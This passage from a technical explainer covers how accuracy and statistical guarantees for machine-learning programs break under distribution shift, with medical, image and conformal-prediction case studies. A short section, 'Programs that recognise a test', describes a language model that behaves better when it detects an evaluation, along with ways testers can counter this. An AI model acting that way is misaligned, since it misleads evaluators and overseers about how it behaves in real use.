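where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each distribution and v measures how flexible the family is. For straight-line classifiers on a plane, v is 3. With δ at 5% and 10,000 examples from each distribution, the allowance is 32 percentage points, and a million examples reduce it to about 4. Modern networks are far more flexible than straight lines, so the bound is more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for putting a number in a certificate.

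### Three ways the data can change

Piratla distinguishes three kinds of distribution shift by which part of the distribution changes:

- In covariate shift, the inputs change, but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Snow on the porch is an example.
- In label shift, some correct answers become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. This happens when a doorbell moves to a quieter street with the same kinds of visitors.
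- In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes, as it did for people on the pavement.

Real changes often combine them. Unlabelled data can reveal new kinds of input, but they cannot reveal a pure concept shift.

Label shift can do serious damage without affecting accuracy. Take a program that screens patients for a disease, with a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of patients who have the disease) and a specificity of 95% (it clears 95% of those who don't). The hospital that tested it treats many patients with the disease, and the clinic that buys it treats few. Each screens 10,000 people:

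| | Hospital, 10% have the disease | Clinic, 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.95% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 15% |

Accuracy rises slightly, while the share of correct alarms falls from two in three to fewer than one in six. With p as the share of people who have the disease, the general formula is

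precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

To keep precision at 67%, the clinic would need a program with a specificity of about 99.5%. A requirement of 94% accuracy would never reveal the problem, and a requirement on precision would reveal it only if someone measured precision at the clinic or put the clinic's own p into the formula.

The formula works here because label shift means that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Patients at two hospitals usually differ in more than how many of them are ill.

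### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a hospital-records software company, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays. They found a 63% chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't (an AUC of 0.63). Guessing would give 50%, and Epic had reported substantially better performance. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

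Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. A program can accurately predict which patients will receive a billing code for sepsis and still poorly predict which patients are about to develop it.

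How well the program worked also depended on the patients. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, in which the program did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests, so the program did slightly worse than random guessing in at least one hospital.

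Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that each hospital can fine-tune on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version at the same sites. The new version is also a different type of model, so local training may account for only part of the improvement.

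The results still depended heavily on the site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of about 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases than it expected, or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

Correcting for prevalence alone can still give the wrong figure. At Michigan, 4.1% of the encounters in the analysis involved sepsis, specificity was 83%, and 13% of alerts were correct. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1.8% involved sepsis. With only prevalence changed, the formula predicts that 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would be correct. The actual figure was 20%, because specificity there was 96%. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally, which seems to be the only way to have found the correct figure here.

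### Rebuilt test sets

The hospitals differed in many ways. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to make the difference as small as possible by repeating the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they took new images from the same larger collection, matched the keywords behind each category, and had two of the researchers stand in for the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and hired crowd workers to label them under the original instructions. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 images, and the new ImageNet set had 10,000.

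Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet:

| Model | Original test set | Rebuilt test set |
|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Wide ResNet (CIFAR-10) | 95.9% | 89.7% |
| Best ImageNet model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

The Wide ResNet would have met a 5% error limit on the original images, but its error rate on the new ones was more than twice that limit.

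Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. Sampling error, at about one point either way, was too small to account for it. Overfitting to the original test images after years of reuse did not fit the results, because the newest models should then have lost the most accuracy. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and more accurate models tended to lose less. The remaining explanation was a difference between the distributions of the original and new images. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the ImageNet scores returned almost exactly to the original level. Choices about which correctly labelled photographs to keep had therefore moved accuracy by more than ten points, even though the project was meant to keep everything the same.

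### Predicting new accuracy from old accuracy

The drops were at least regular. On CIFAR-10, a model's new accuracy was close to

1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%,

and a similar line with a slope of 1.11 fitted the ImageNet results. If such lines were common, a maker could perhaps forecast how a program would do on new data from its result on old data.

Miller and colleagues compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models on the distribution each was trained for with their accuracy on a different one, using a scale that stretches the values near 0% and 100%. A straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet images and 98.4% on satellite photographs, where the old images dated from 2002 to 2013 and the new ones from 2016 to 2018. Older methods and modern networks fell on the same lines. Longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model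 along its line but not off it.

The main exception was a set of tissue samples from breast cancer patients, in which the program has to recognise tumours. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and the new samples came from a hospital not in the training data. Models that were right on 95% of the old samples scored between about 50%, the level of guessing, and 95% on the new ones. Averaging each model's score over ten training runs did not remove the variation. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, a line accounted for only 54% of the variation among models trained from scratch.

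Other researchers have found cases where the trend reverses. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) cites published results on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where models that did better on data like their training data did worse on new data. The training data for this task contain well-known shortcuts, and the new tests differed severely from that data. A shortcut can reverse the ranking. Suppose a superficial clue gives the right answer 90% of the time in the old data and 50% in the new, while understanding the sentences gives it 85% of the time in both. A model that relies on the clue then scores 5 points higher on the old data than a model that understands the sentences, but 35 points lower on the new data.

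*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) deliberately produced a case where models with higher accuracy on the old distribution had lower accuracy on a new one. The models classified handwritten digits whose colour partly indicated the answer, and colour was a weaker clue in the new distribution. The reversal appeared when some training labels were wrong and training continued until the models fitted even those labels. With clean labels, or when training stopped early, accuracy on the two distributions rose together as usual. Whether high accuracy on the old distribution is a good sign can therefore depend on label errors and training choices that a buyer never sees.

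The regularity holds for many shifts and helps researchers tell which model is better. It is much less useful for an accuracy requirement, because the lines have different slopes and positions, and the old data don't show where the line for a new distribution lies or whether there is one. To find out, the doorbell's maker would have to label images from the new country and test several detectors on them, but once it had those labeled images, it could test its own detector directly.

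### Guarantees moved to other data

Statistical guarantees have the same weakness as the accuracy figures behind them. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, fine-tuned six open language models to label network traffic as normal or as one of four kinds of attack. Each model returns every label whose probability is above a threshold. Li used labelled traffic to choose thresholds so that the returned labels would nearly always include the correct one. On traffic from the same source, the correct label was missing only about 3% to 5% of the time.

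Li then applied each model, with its threshold, to traffic from a different dataset. Two datasets and six models made 12 transfers, each with 2,000 samples. None of the prediction sets in any transfer contained the correct label. The models' top guesses were still right on 0.6% to 78% of the samples, depending on the transfer, but the models were much less confident than before. One model's threshold for including a label was a probability of 98.8%, and it never assigned the correct label more than 86.6%.

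Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, so an operator could have noticed the problem immediately, without any labels. Zero coverage is also less dangerous if the program treats an empty set as "unknown" and passes the case to a person. In the worst transfer, however, about 4% of the sets were not empty, and all of them were wrong.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, got a much better result with software that flags sentences in a medical document that an AI-written summary seems to have wrongly left out. They chose thresholds on each of five document collections so that, on average, at most 15% of a document's important omissions would go unflagged, then applied those thresholds to the other four collections. The average unflagged share stayed within the limit in 19 of the 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other.

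The thresholds worked in 19 of the 20 transfers because they were cautious. On their own collections, they left only about 2% to 10% of omissions unflagged, so in most transfers that rate could rise without exceeding the limit. The results probably also differ from Li's partly because a single general-purpose model scored the sentences in every collection, while Li's models had learned to make confident predictions about one network. Bedi and colleagues point out that the guarantee did not apply to any of the 20 transfers. The 19 successes also don't mean that the next transfer has a 95% chance of success, since all 20 involve the same five collections.

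A simpler change, from short documents to long ones, had a worse effect. The same software also flags invented statements in summaries, with a limit of 15% on the share of documents that contain an unflagged one. For one collection, that share was 17.5% when thresholds chosen on short documents were applied to long ones. Longer documents have more sentences in which the software can miss an invention. If each sentence had a 0.5% chance of being an unflagged invention, 14% of documents with 30 sentences would contain at least one, and 18% of those with 40.

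The correct answers were also uncertain. A language model had decided which omissions counted as important, and two clinicians then did the same for a few documents. On the same 15 records of conversations between doctors and patients, with the same thresholds, the software failed to flag 3.3% of important omissions according to the language model's labels, 6.7% according to the first clinician's and 21.0% according to the second's. These figures are rough because there were so few documents, but a hospital that agreed with the second clinician could not rely on the 15% limit.

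### What a proof covers when the data change

If a proof shows that a program is right on every input in a region R, the program is right there under any distribution of inputs. Its error rate on Q is therefore at most the share of inputs from Q that fall outside R, since the program may be wrong on all of those.

A program can also check whether an input is in the region that a proof covers. If the proof covers keys from 1 to 1,000,000, a line of code can reject any other key, and you can count the rejections without labeling any data. A statistical guarantee allows no such check, because you cannot tell from a single photograph whether it came from the distribution used for evaluation or a different one.

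| Change in the data | Error rate measured on P | Proof of correctness on R |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in R become more or less common | May no longer be right | Still holds |
| New inputs appear outside R | May no longer be right | Does not cover them |
| The correct answers change | May no longer be right | Holds only for the old answers |

A formal guarantee may not hold after the data changes. The learned database index described earlier predicts a record's position to within 100 places, whichever key a user looks up. If someone inserts 500 new records at the front of the table, every old record moves by 500 places. The proof is still valid for the old table, but a search for any of the old records now looks in the wrong place.

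Proofs about the images close to particular photographs remain true when the doorbell camera is moved to a snowy country, but the new photographs fall outside all the regions those proofs cover. Certified accuracy is an average over test images, so it can fall on new data like any other accuracy figure.

Wing suggests proving properties for a whole class of distributions, such as all those similar to the one used in testing. This requires describing the class, and Wing notes a risk of circular reasoning, because the description may rest on the same assumptions used to build the model. One way to avoid this is to check the description separately with statistical tests.

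Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, try to combine a test with a proof. They assume that only the inputs change, by an average distance of at most ρ, and that a verifier has proved a limit L on how fast the program's loss can change as the input moves. (The loss is a score from 0 to 1 for how wrong an answer is.) Their bound is

loss on Q ≤ loss on P + ρ × L.

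With ρ at 0.01 and L at 2, the loss could rise by at most 2 percentage points.

The bound needs a further assumption. A detector that never reports a person gives the same output for every image, so its L is 0 and the formula implies that its loss cannot rise. Yet if the share of images with people rises from 2% to 80%, its error rate rises by the same amount. The proof does not account for cases where the correct answer differs between two nearby inputs but the program's output does not. A valid bound would also have to limit how fast the correct answer changes, and a verifier cannot supply that limit because it does not have the correct answers.

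### Programs that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Suppose a model follows its instructions carefully when a request looks like an evaluation, and less carefully otherwise. Real requests are then to this model what snow is to detector B, and adding more tests would not reveal the difference if the model recognised them all.

Developers have reported signs that some of their recent models can tell when they are being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may still act the same outside it, but there is less reason to assume that it does.

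Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by taking test requests from real use. They can also train a classifier to tell test requests from real ones, much as Ben-David and colleagues do to estimate the distance between two distributions. If the classifier succeeds, the model could probably tell them apart too, though the model may still detect a difference that the classifier misses.

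## Renewing the guarantee after the data change

The doorbell's maker can sometimes extend its certificate to new customers without starting again. If it knows how the mix of images has changed, it can reweight its old test results. If only the share of images with a person has changed, it can correct for that change. If it can't rely on either condition, it has to label new images.

### Reweighting the old examples

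Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of image x in the old and new data, and let e(x) be the chance that the program is wrong about x. Summing over all images, the new error rate is

err_Q(h) = Σ q(x) × e(x) = Σ p(x) × w(x) × e(x), where w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

The last sum is an average over the old data in which each error counts w(x) times. The maker can therefore estimate it from n old labelled examples:

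estimated err_Q(h) = (1/n) × (the sum of w(xᵢ) over the examples that the program got wrong).

Statisticians call w the density ratio and the method importance weighting. The method assumes that e(x) is the same in both settings, so it can correct for covariate shift but not for concept shift. It also can't account for kinds of image that never occur in the old data, such as snowy scenes.

Suppose the maker has 1,000 labelled images, and night images rise from 10% of the total to 50%, as in the earlier example:

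| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Share of old images | 90% | 10% |
| Share of new images | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.56 | 5 |
| Labelled old images | 900 | 100 |
| Errors | 18 | 12 |
| Weighted errors | 10 | 60 |

The old error rate was 30 in 1,000, or 3%. The estimate for the new data is 70 in 1,000, or 7%, so a detector that met a 5% limit no longer does.

This estimate is less certain than one from 1,000 new images, because it depends mostly on the 100 night images. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

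(Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)².

Here the 1,000 old images are worth 1,000² / 2,778, or 360, new ones. If only 1% of the old images had been taken at night, they would be worth about 40, and a single error on a night image would add 5 percentage points to the estimate. In the example above, the rule somewhat overstates what the old images are worth, because most of the errors are on the heavily weighted images. The standard error is about 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 for 360 new images.

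For photographs, nobody knows q(x)/p(x), but the maker can estimate it without any new labels. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. An input's weight is proportional to c/(1 − c), where c is the classifier's probability that the input is new, so an input with a c of 0.8 gets four times the weight of one with a c of 0.5. With one type of classifier, they had to keep c between 0.01 and 0.99 because about 2% of the estimates were exactly 1, which would make the weight infinite.

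The method works best when the old and new images are hard to tell apart. If the classifier correctly labels nearly every image as old or new, c is close to 0 for almost all the old images, and the few exceptions get nearly all the weight.

### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Under label shift, the weight depends only on the correct answer. It is that answer's share of the new data divided by its share of the old. Suppose a detector misses 10% of people and raises false alarms on 5% of empty images. On a street where 5% of images contain a person, its error rate is

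0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 5% = 5.25%.

If the maker doesn't know what share of the new images contain a person, it can estimate that share from the detector's outputs. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) studies this problem, assuming pure label shift. If the detector flags 9.25% of the new images, the correction used earlier for a language model's labels gives an estimated share of (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5%.

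This goes wrong if the images have changed too. Suppose 5% of images still contain a person, but rain on the lens raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 8%. The detector now flags 12.1% of images, so the formula gives 8.4% as the share of images with a person and 5.4% as the error rate, when the true error rate is 8.1%. The maker could not detect this from the number of flagged images, because more visitors would have the same effect.

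Another approach uses the program's confidence. A program is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy, so the maker could estimate accuracy by averaging the program's confidence over the unlabelled images. But a program that was calibrated on the old data may not stay calibrated on the new data.

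*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes kidney disease models that could return one answer or several, under a procedure meant to include the right one for 90% of patients. On hospital records from a different source, a logistic regression model gave a single answer for every patient. This would look like good performance to anyone judging the model by how decisive it was, but about three quarters of the answers were wrong.

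A few new labels make these estimates much safer. Prediction-powered inference, described earlier, uses a small human-labelled sample to correct the estimate from a large machine-labelled one. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that if the two samples come from different distributions, the user has to decide which population the result should describe and account for the difference. Choosing the images for human labelling at random from the new ones is simplest, because it requires no weights.

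### Abstaining with a guarantee

The maker can let the program answer "unknown" and use labelled data to choose the threshold for doing so, instead of measuring a fixed program's accuracy. Conformal prediction, a widely used method for this, returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

Suppose the maker has 99 labelled images that it didn't use for training and wants the set to contain the right answer 95% of the time. It scores each image by how poorly the right answer fits, for example 1 minus the probability that the network gave to that answer, and takes the 95th lowest score as the threshold. For a new image, the detector scores each possible answer the same way and keeps those that score no higher than the threshold. It reports an answer if only one remains, and "unknown" if both or neither remain.

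If the new image comes from the same distribution, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This holds however inaccurate the network is, though an inaccurate one will produce more sets with both answers. The proof requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but old and new images usually aren't if the distribution has changed.

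Even with the 95% guarantee, the detector can be wrong on more than 5% of the images to which it gives a single answer. If 60% of images get both answers, all of those count as successes, and the permitted errors can all fall on the other 40%, making the detector wrong on up to 12.5% of them. Like the guarantee for Sun and colleagues' cascades, the 95% is only an average over possible labelled samples.

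Conformal risk control extends the method to other kinds of error. As *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains, it limits the average of any bounded loss that moves in one direction as the threshold changes. It also requires exchangeability.

The maker can use exact binomial tests to limit the error rate among the answers the detector gives. It starts with a strict confidence threshold, at which the detector answers few images, and tests whether the error rate on those images is below the limit. It then lowers the threshold in fixed steps, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last threshold that passed. Every test can use the full δ, because the maker can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes. Gogulapati's 315 abstention rules, by contrast, had to share δ.

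Tibshirani and colleagues adapted conformal prediction to covariate shift. They weight each old score by its density ratio, and the threshold is the score below which 95% of the total weight lies. The total includes the new image's own weight, which is placed above all the old scores. If that weight is more than 5% of the total, no threshold is high enough, so the set contains every answer and the program abstains. In the day and night example, the old weights add up to 1,000, so the program would abstain on any new image with a weight above about 53.

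They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. A linear model predicted the noise from five features, and the method returned a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. They created a shift with known weights by resampling the data, and averaged the results over 5,000 runs:

| Test data and method | Ranges containing the true value |
|---|---|
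| No shift, ordinary method | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary method | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

The results varied more from run to run with weights than without. Weighting reduced the effective sample size, which explained the extra variation, since the ordinary method varied about as much when run on only that many examples.

The estimated weights succeeded with five features, but a photograph has thousands of pixels, so they may not work as well for the doorbell. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the guarantee depends on knowing the density ratio exactly or approximating it well. For label shift, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits the corresponding method to Podkopaev and Ramdas, and *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends the weighting to programs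 that abstain.

### Selective prediction when the traffic changes

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested what reweighting can repair in a program that sorts requests to a digital assistant. The program answers only if its confidence is above a threshold, and the target was for at least 90% of its answers to be right. Out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the program's categories, made up 6.25% of the calibration data, and the researchers varied that share in the deployment data. They used five trained models with 30 repetitions each.

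When out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the old threshold let precision, the share of answers that were right, fall to 75.3%. About one answer in four was wrong, when the certificate had allowed one in ten. The researchers then tried two corrections for the new mix:

| Correction | Precision | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the true label frequencies | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Weights estimated with a classifier | 86.7% | 68.7% |

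The program met the target again with exact weights, but it left more than half of the requests to someone else. When the weights were estimated, it answered many more requests but missed the target. It gave roughly 30 wrong answers per 1,000 requests with exact weights and 90 with estimated ones. A team using estimated weights could easily think it had restored the guarantee, since the program would be answering plenty of requests and nobody would have checked the answers.

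The researchers also simulated concept shift by turning some of the program's confident correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. This could happen if a company moved one kind of request to another department. The density ratio is then 1 for every request, so reweighting changes nothing.

Only recalibrating on new labels helped. When 5% of the eligible answers became errors, it brought precision to 91.3%, with the program answering 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no repetition produced a threshold that passed, so the program had to abstain on every request. This is probably because the new errors were among its most confident answers, where a stricter threshold could not remove them.

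The monitor was slow to detect this kind of change. It checked two signals at 40 points and obtained labels for 5% of the traffic. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time.

Small shifts take a long time to find. Suppose a program's error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%. A single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 540 labelled answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the team labels one answer in twenty, the program will have given about 10,800 answers by then, with about 270 more errors than at the old rate. Testing repeatedly would require still more labels, because each test would need a lower chance of a false alarm to keep the overall chance at 5%.

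### Separate guarantees for each class

Separate error limits for each class still hold when the mixture of classes changes, like the earlier limits for day and night. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The study used compressed versions of 11 language models to accept or reject statements extracted from patients' records. If the compressed model was not confident enough, the case went to the full-size model. The certificate set a target limit of 5% on how often the two would disagree on the cases that the compressed model kept.

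A single threshold for all decisions kept the average disagreement rate low, but the rate differed widely between classes. When one model, OpenBioLLM-70B, rejected a statement, the full-size model disagreed 17.4% of the time. Rejections were a small share of its decisions, so they hardly affected the average.

Lazem and Teahan then varied the share of rejections from 5% to 50% without changing the thresholds. With a single threshold, the worst of the 11 models exceeded the 5% target at every share, with disagreement between 5.7% and 9.5%. With a separate threshold for each decision, the worst model's disagreement stayed between 2.7% and 3.9%.

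Setting a separate threshold for each class requires enough examples of each. Only 91 of OpenBioLLM-70B's 1,250 calibration decisions were rejections. Even if the full-size model had agreed with all 91, the upper limit on disagreement would have been 7.3%, so every rejection had to go to the full-size model. The same happened with two other models. Overall, the compressed models sent between 1.1% and 20.2% of cases to the full-size model.

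The certificate covers agreement with the full-size model, which may be wrong about the patient. It also groups cases by the compressed model's decision, so it holds for a new mix only if the cases that receive each decision are like the calibration cases that received it. That is a stronger assumption than label shift. In the earlier screening example, label shift alone would have broken a limit on the share of wrong alarms, but not limits grouped by the true condition.

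This takes many more test answers when there are many classes. Priye and colleagues calculate how many answers a test needs for an 80% chance of certifying a 10% error limit. With a true error rate of 5% and δ set at 5% for all the groups together, one group needs 179 answers, while 50 groups need 450 each, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407.

A separate guarantee for each class does not protect against changes within a class. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested image classifiers on altered images and vocabularies, and found that calibrating each class on old data did not fix the worst classes. Calibrating on labels from the new data helped, but it required many labels and produced larger sets of answers. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets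 under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that unlabelled new data is not enough in general. A useful guarantee for every class needs an assumption about how the right answers depend on the inputs.

### Auditing a fresh sample

With a random sample of new, correctly labelled examples, the maker can repeat the original test without assuming anything about the shift. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, get more from a small sample by splitting it in two. They train an audit model on one half to predict whether the old program is right about a given input, and use the other half to choose the conformal threshold. With the audit model, the program can return larger prediction sets for inputs it is likely to get wrong. A poor audit model makes the sets less useful, but the average guarantee still holds because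 the threshold comes from new data.

In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) goes further and replaces the old certificate with a new audit every time the system makes a decision. The system is for electricity grids, whose operators need to know whether the failure of any single line would overload another. Fully simulating every possible failure takes too long, so they use a fast approximation to decide which failures they can skip. A new control program can push the grid into conditions where the approximation is wrong.

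For each new state of the grid, the method works as follows:

1. The fast approximation gives every possible failure a danger score.
2. A random sample of the failures goes through the full simulation.
3. The software tests skip thresholds on that sample, from the strictest upwards, and stops at the first one that fails.
4. It fully simulates every failure that scores above the last threshold to pass, and skips the rest.

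With 90% confidence, at most 15% of the failures below the threshold would cause an overload. For the failures that nobody simulated, the limit rises to 18.75% if the sample included a fifth of the group. The guarantee holds no matter how the grid has changed, because the sample comes from the same list of failures that the guarantee covers. If the approximation becomes useless, no threshold passes and the software simulates everything.

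The sample can be small. If it contains no overloads, 15 simulated failures from below the threshold are enough for a 15% limit, 22 for a 10% limit and 45 for a 5% limit. (The experiments needed somewhat more, because the software also chose the sample size from the results.)

On a test grid with 1,354 connection points, a threshold calibrated on old data missed overloads in 67.1% of the skipped cases after conditions changed. The audit reduced this to 1.1%, with the software running 47% of the full simulations. In another test, Manoharan replaced the grid's control policy with one that minimised cost and ignored line failures. The old threshold missed overloads in 16.6% of the skipped cases and the audited one in 4.3%, but the audited version had to run 84% of the simulations.

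The power grid suits this method unusually well because a computer can supply the right answer in about 12 milliseconds. A company that sorts each day's invoices overnight could similarly have people label a random sample and check the results before it releases the batch. The doorbell has to respond while the visitor is still at the door, which leaves no time for such a check. Its maker can audit last month's images, but applying the result to next month's assumes that the images will be similar.

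### A maintenance procedure

The maker should record what it tested in enough detail that someone else could recognise a change. The record should include the dates and countries, the camera models, the labelling rules, the share of each class and slice, the detector's version and threshold, and the share of images on which it abstained. The maker should also keep a sample of the test images to compare with new inputs later.

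Some events should trigger a new test automatically, such as a launch in another country, a new lens or a change to the labelling rules. The maker can also watch for signals that don't require labels, such as a jump in the share of images that the detector flags or gives no answer for. Such a signal is a good reason to label a sample, but not to withdraw the product. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of models during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that two standard methods detected a shift on every task but could not distinguish the tasks where the guarantee collapsed from those where it held up.

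Concept shift may trigger no alarm at all, so the maker also needs to label a random sample on a fixed schedule. Customer complaints can't replace it, because owners rarely learn about a visitor that the detector missed. Suppose the maker checks the 5% limit on misses with 208 new images of people, using a 5% chance of error for each verdict:

| People missed, out of 208 | What the sample shows | Response |
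|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | The miss rate is below 5% | Renew the certificate |
| 6 to 16 | Neither | Suspend the certificate and test a new, larger sample |
| 17 or more | The miss rate is above 5% | Restrict or withdraw the detector |

On the busy road, finding 208 images of people means looking through about 10,400 random images, which takes roughly 14 hours at five seconds each. If the maker wants 95% confidence that all twelve monthly certificates in a year are correct, it has to divide δ by twelve. The smallest test, which allows no misses, then grows from 59 images of people to 107.

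The maker should decide in advance when the detector must abstain and what happens when it does. For example, the doorbell could send the owner the picture with the message "possible visitor". The detector should abstain under any condition, such as a blocked lens, that the camera can recognise and the record does not cover. It must still answer the minimum share of images that the requirement sets.

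When a check fails, the detector's seller may claim that a different threshold would still work. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, study how an auditor can refute this claim. The auditor rejects it only if every permitted threshold fails its own test on fresh labelled data. Each test can use the full δ, because if the claim is true, some threshold works, and the auditor can wrongly reject the claim only if that threshold fails its test. More complicated rules for when to answer take more data to rule out, especially if the program may abstain often. In simulations where the rule could combine up to four ranges of scores, ruling it out took 4.4 times as much extra data when the program had to answer only half of inputs as when it had to answer 90%.

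If every permitted threshold fails, the maker should withdraw the detector for the affected customers, then retrain it and test it on new images before restoring it. The maker also needs a quick way to withdraw the detector, such as a remote switch that returns the doorbell to its plain motion sensor.

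## Meeting the accuracy rules for medical devices, EU law and aviation

The doorbell's maker can set its own error limits and judge whether the detector meets them, but a company whose program diagnoses patients, screens job applicants or helps to fly an aircraft must also satisfy a regulator or a law. US medical-device rules rely mostly on clinical trials. The EU's AI Act lets the company choose its accuracy figure but requires it to publish that figure. European aviation proposals start from the conditions in which the program will operate.

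### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. It reports whether a patient has more than a mild form of the disease, and no clinician needs to read the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI diagnostic system it had authorised in any field of medicine.

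The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care offices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. A certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic pictures with another camera. Three expert readers graded those pictures, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. The program's maker paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the program beforehand and denied the maker access to the program and the results until the data were final.

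The program and the readers both gave a result for 819 patients. The program detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it (a sensitivity of 87.4%) and correctly reported no disease in 556 of the 621 who didn't (a specificity of 89.5%). The published figures differ slightly because they come from a statistical model that the researchers had specified in advance. The model corrects specificity for the extra high-risk patients they recruited.

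| | Value to rule out | Target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The trial's statistical test compared the results with the lower pair of values, 75% and 77.5%. The researchers used the higher pair, 85% and 82.5%, to choose the sample size. The trial is best known for beating these higher targets, which the FDA's decision summary calls "performance thresholds". With 149 patients who had the disease, the test would have at least an 85% chance of ruling out a sensitivity of 75% if the program's true sensitivity were 85%.

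The trial therefore showed convincingly that sensitivity is above 75% and specificity is above even its higher target. It did not show that sensitivity is above 85%, because the interval starts at 81.8%. A program with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would find at least 173 of 198 cases in about 20% of such trials. To show that sensitivity is above 85% by the trial's own standard, IDx-DR would have had to find 179 of the 198 (90.4%).

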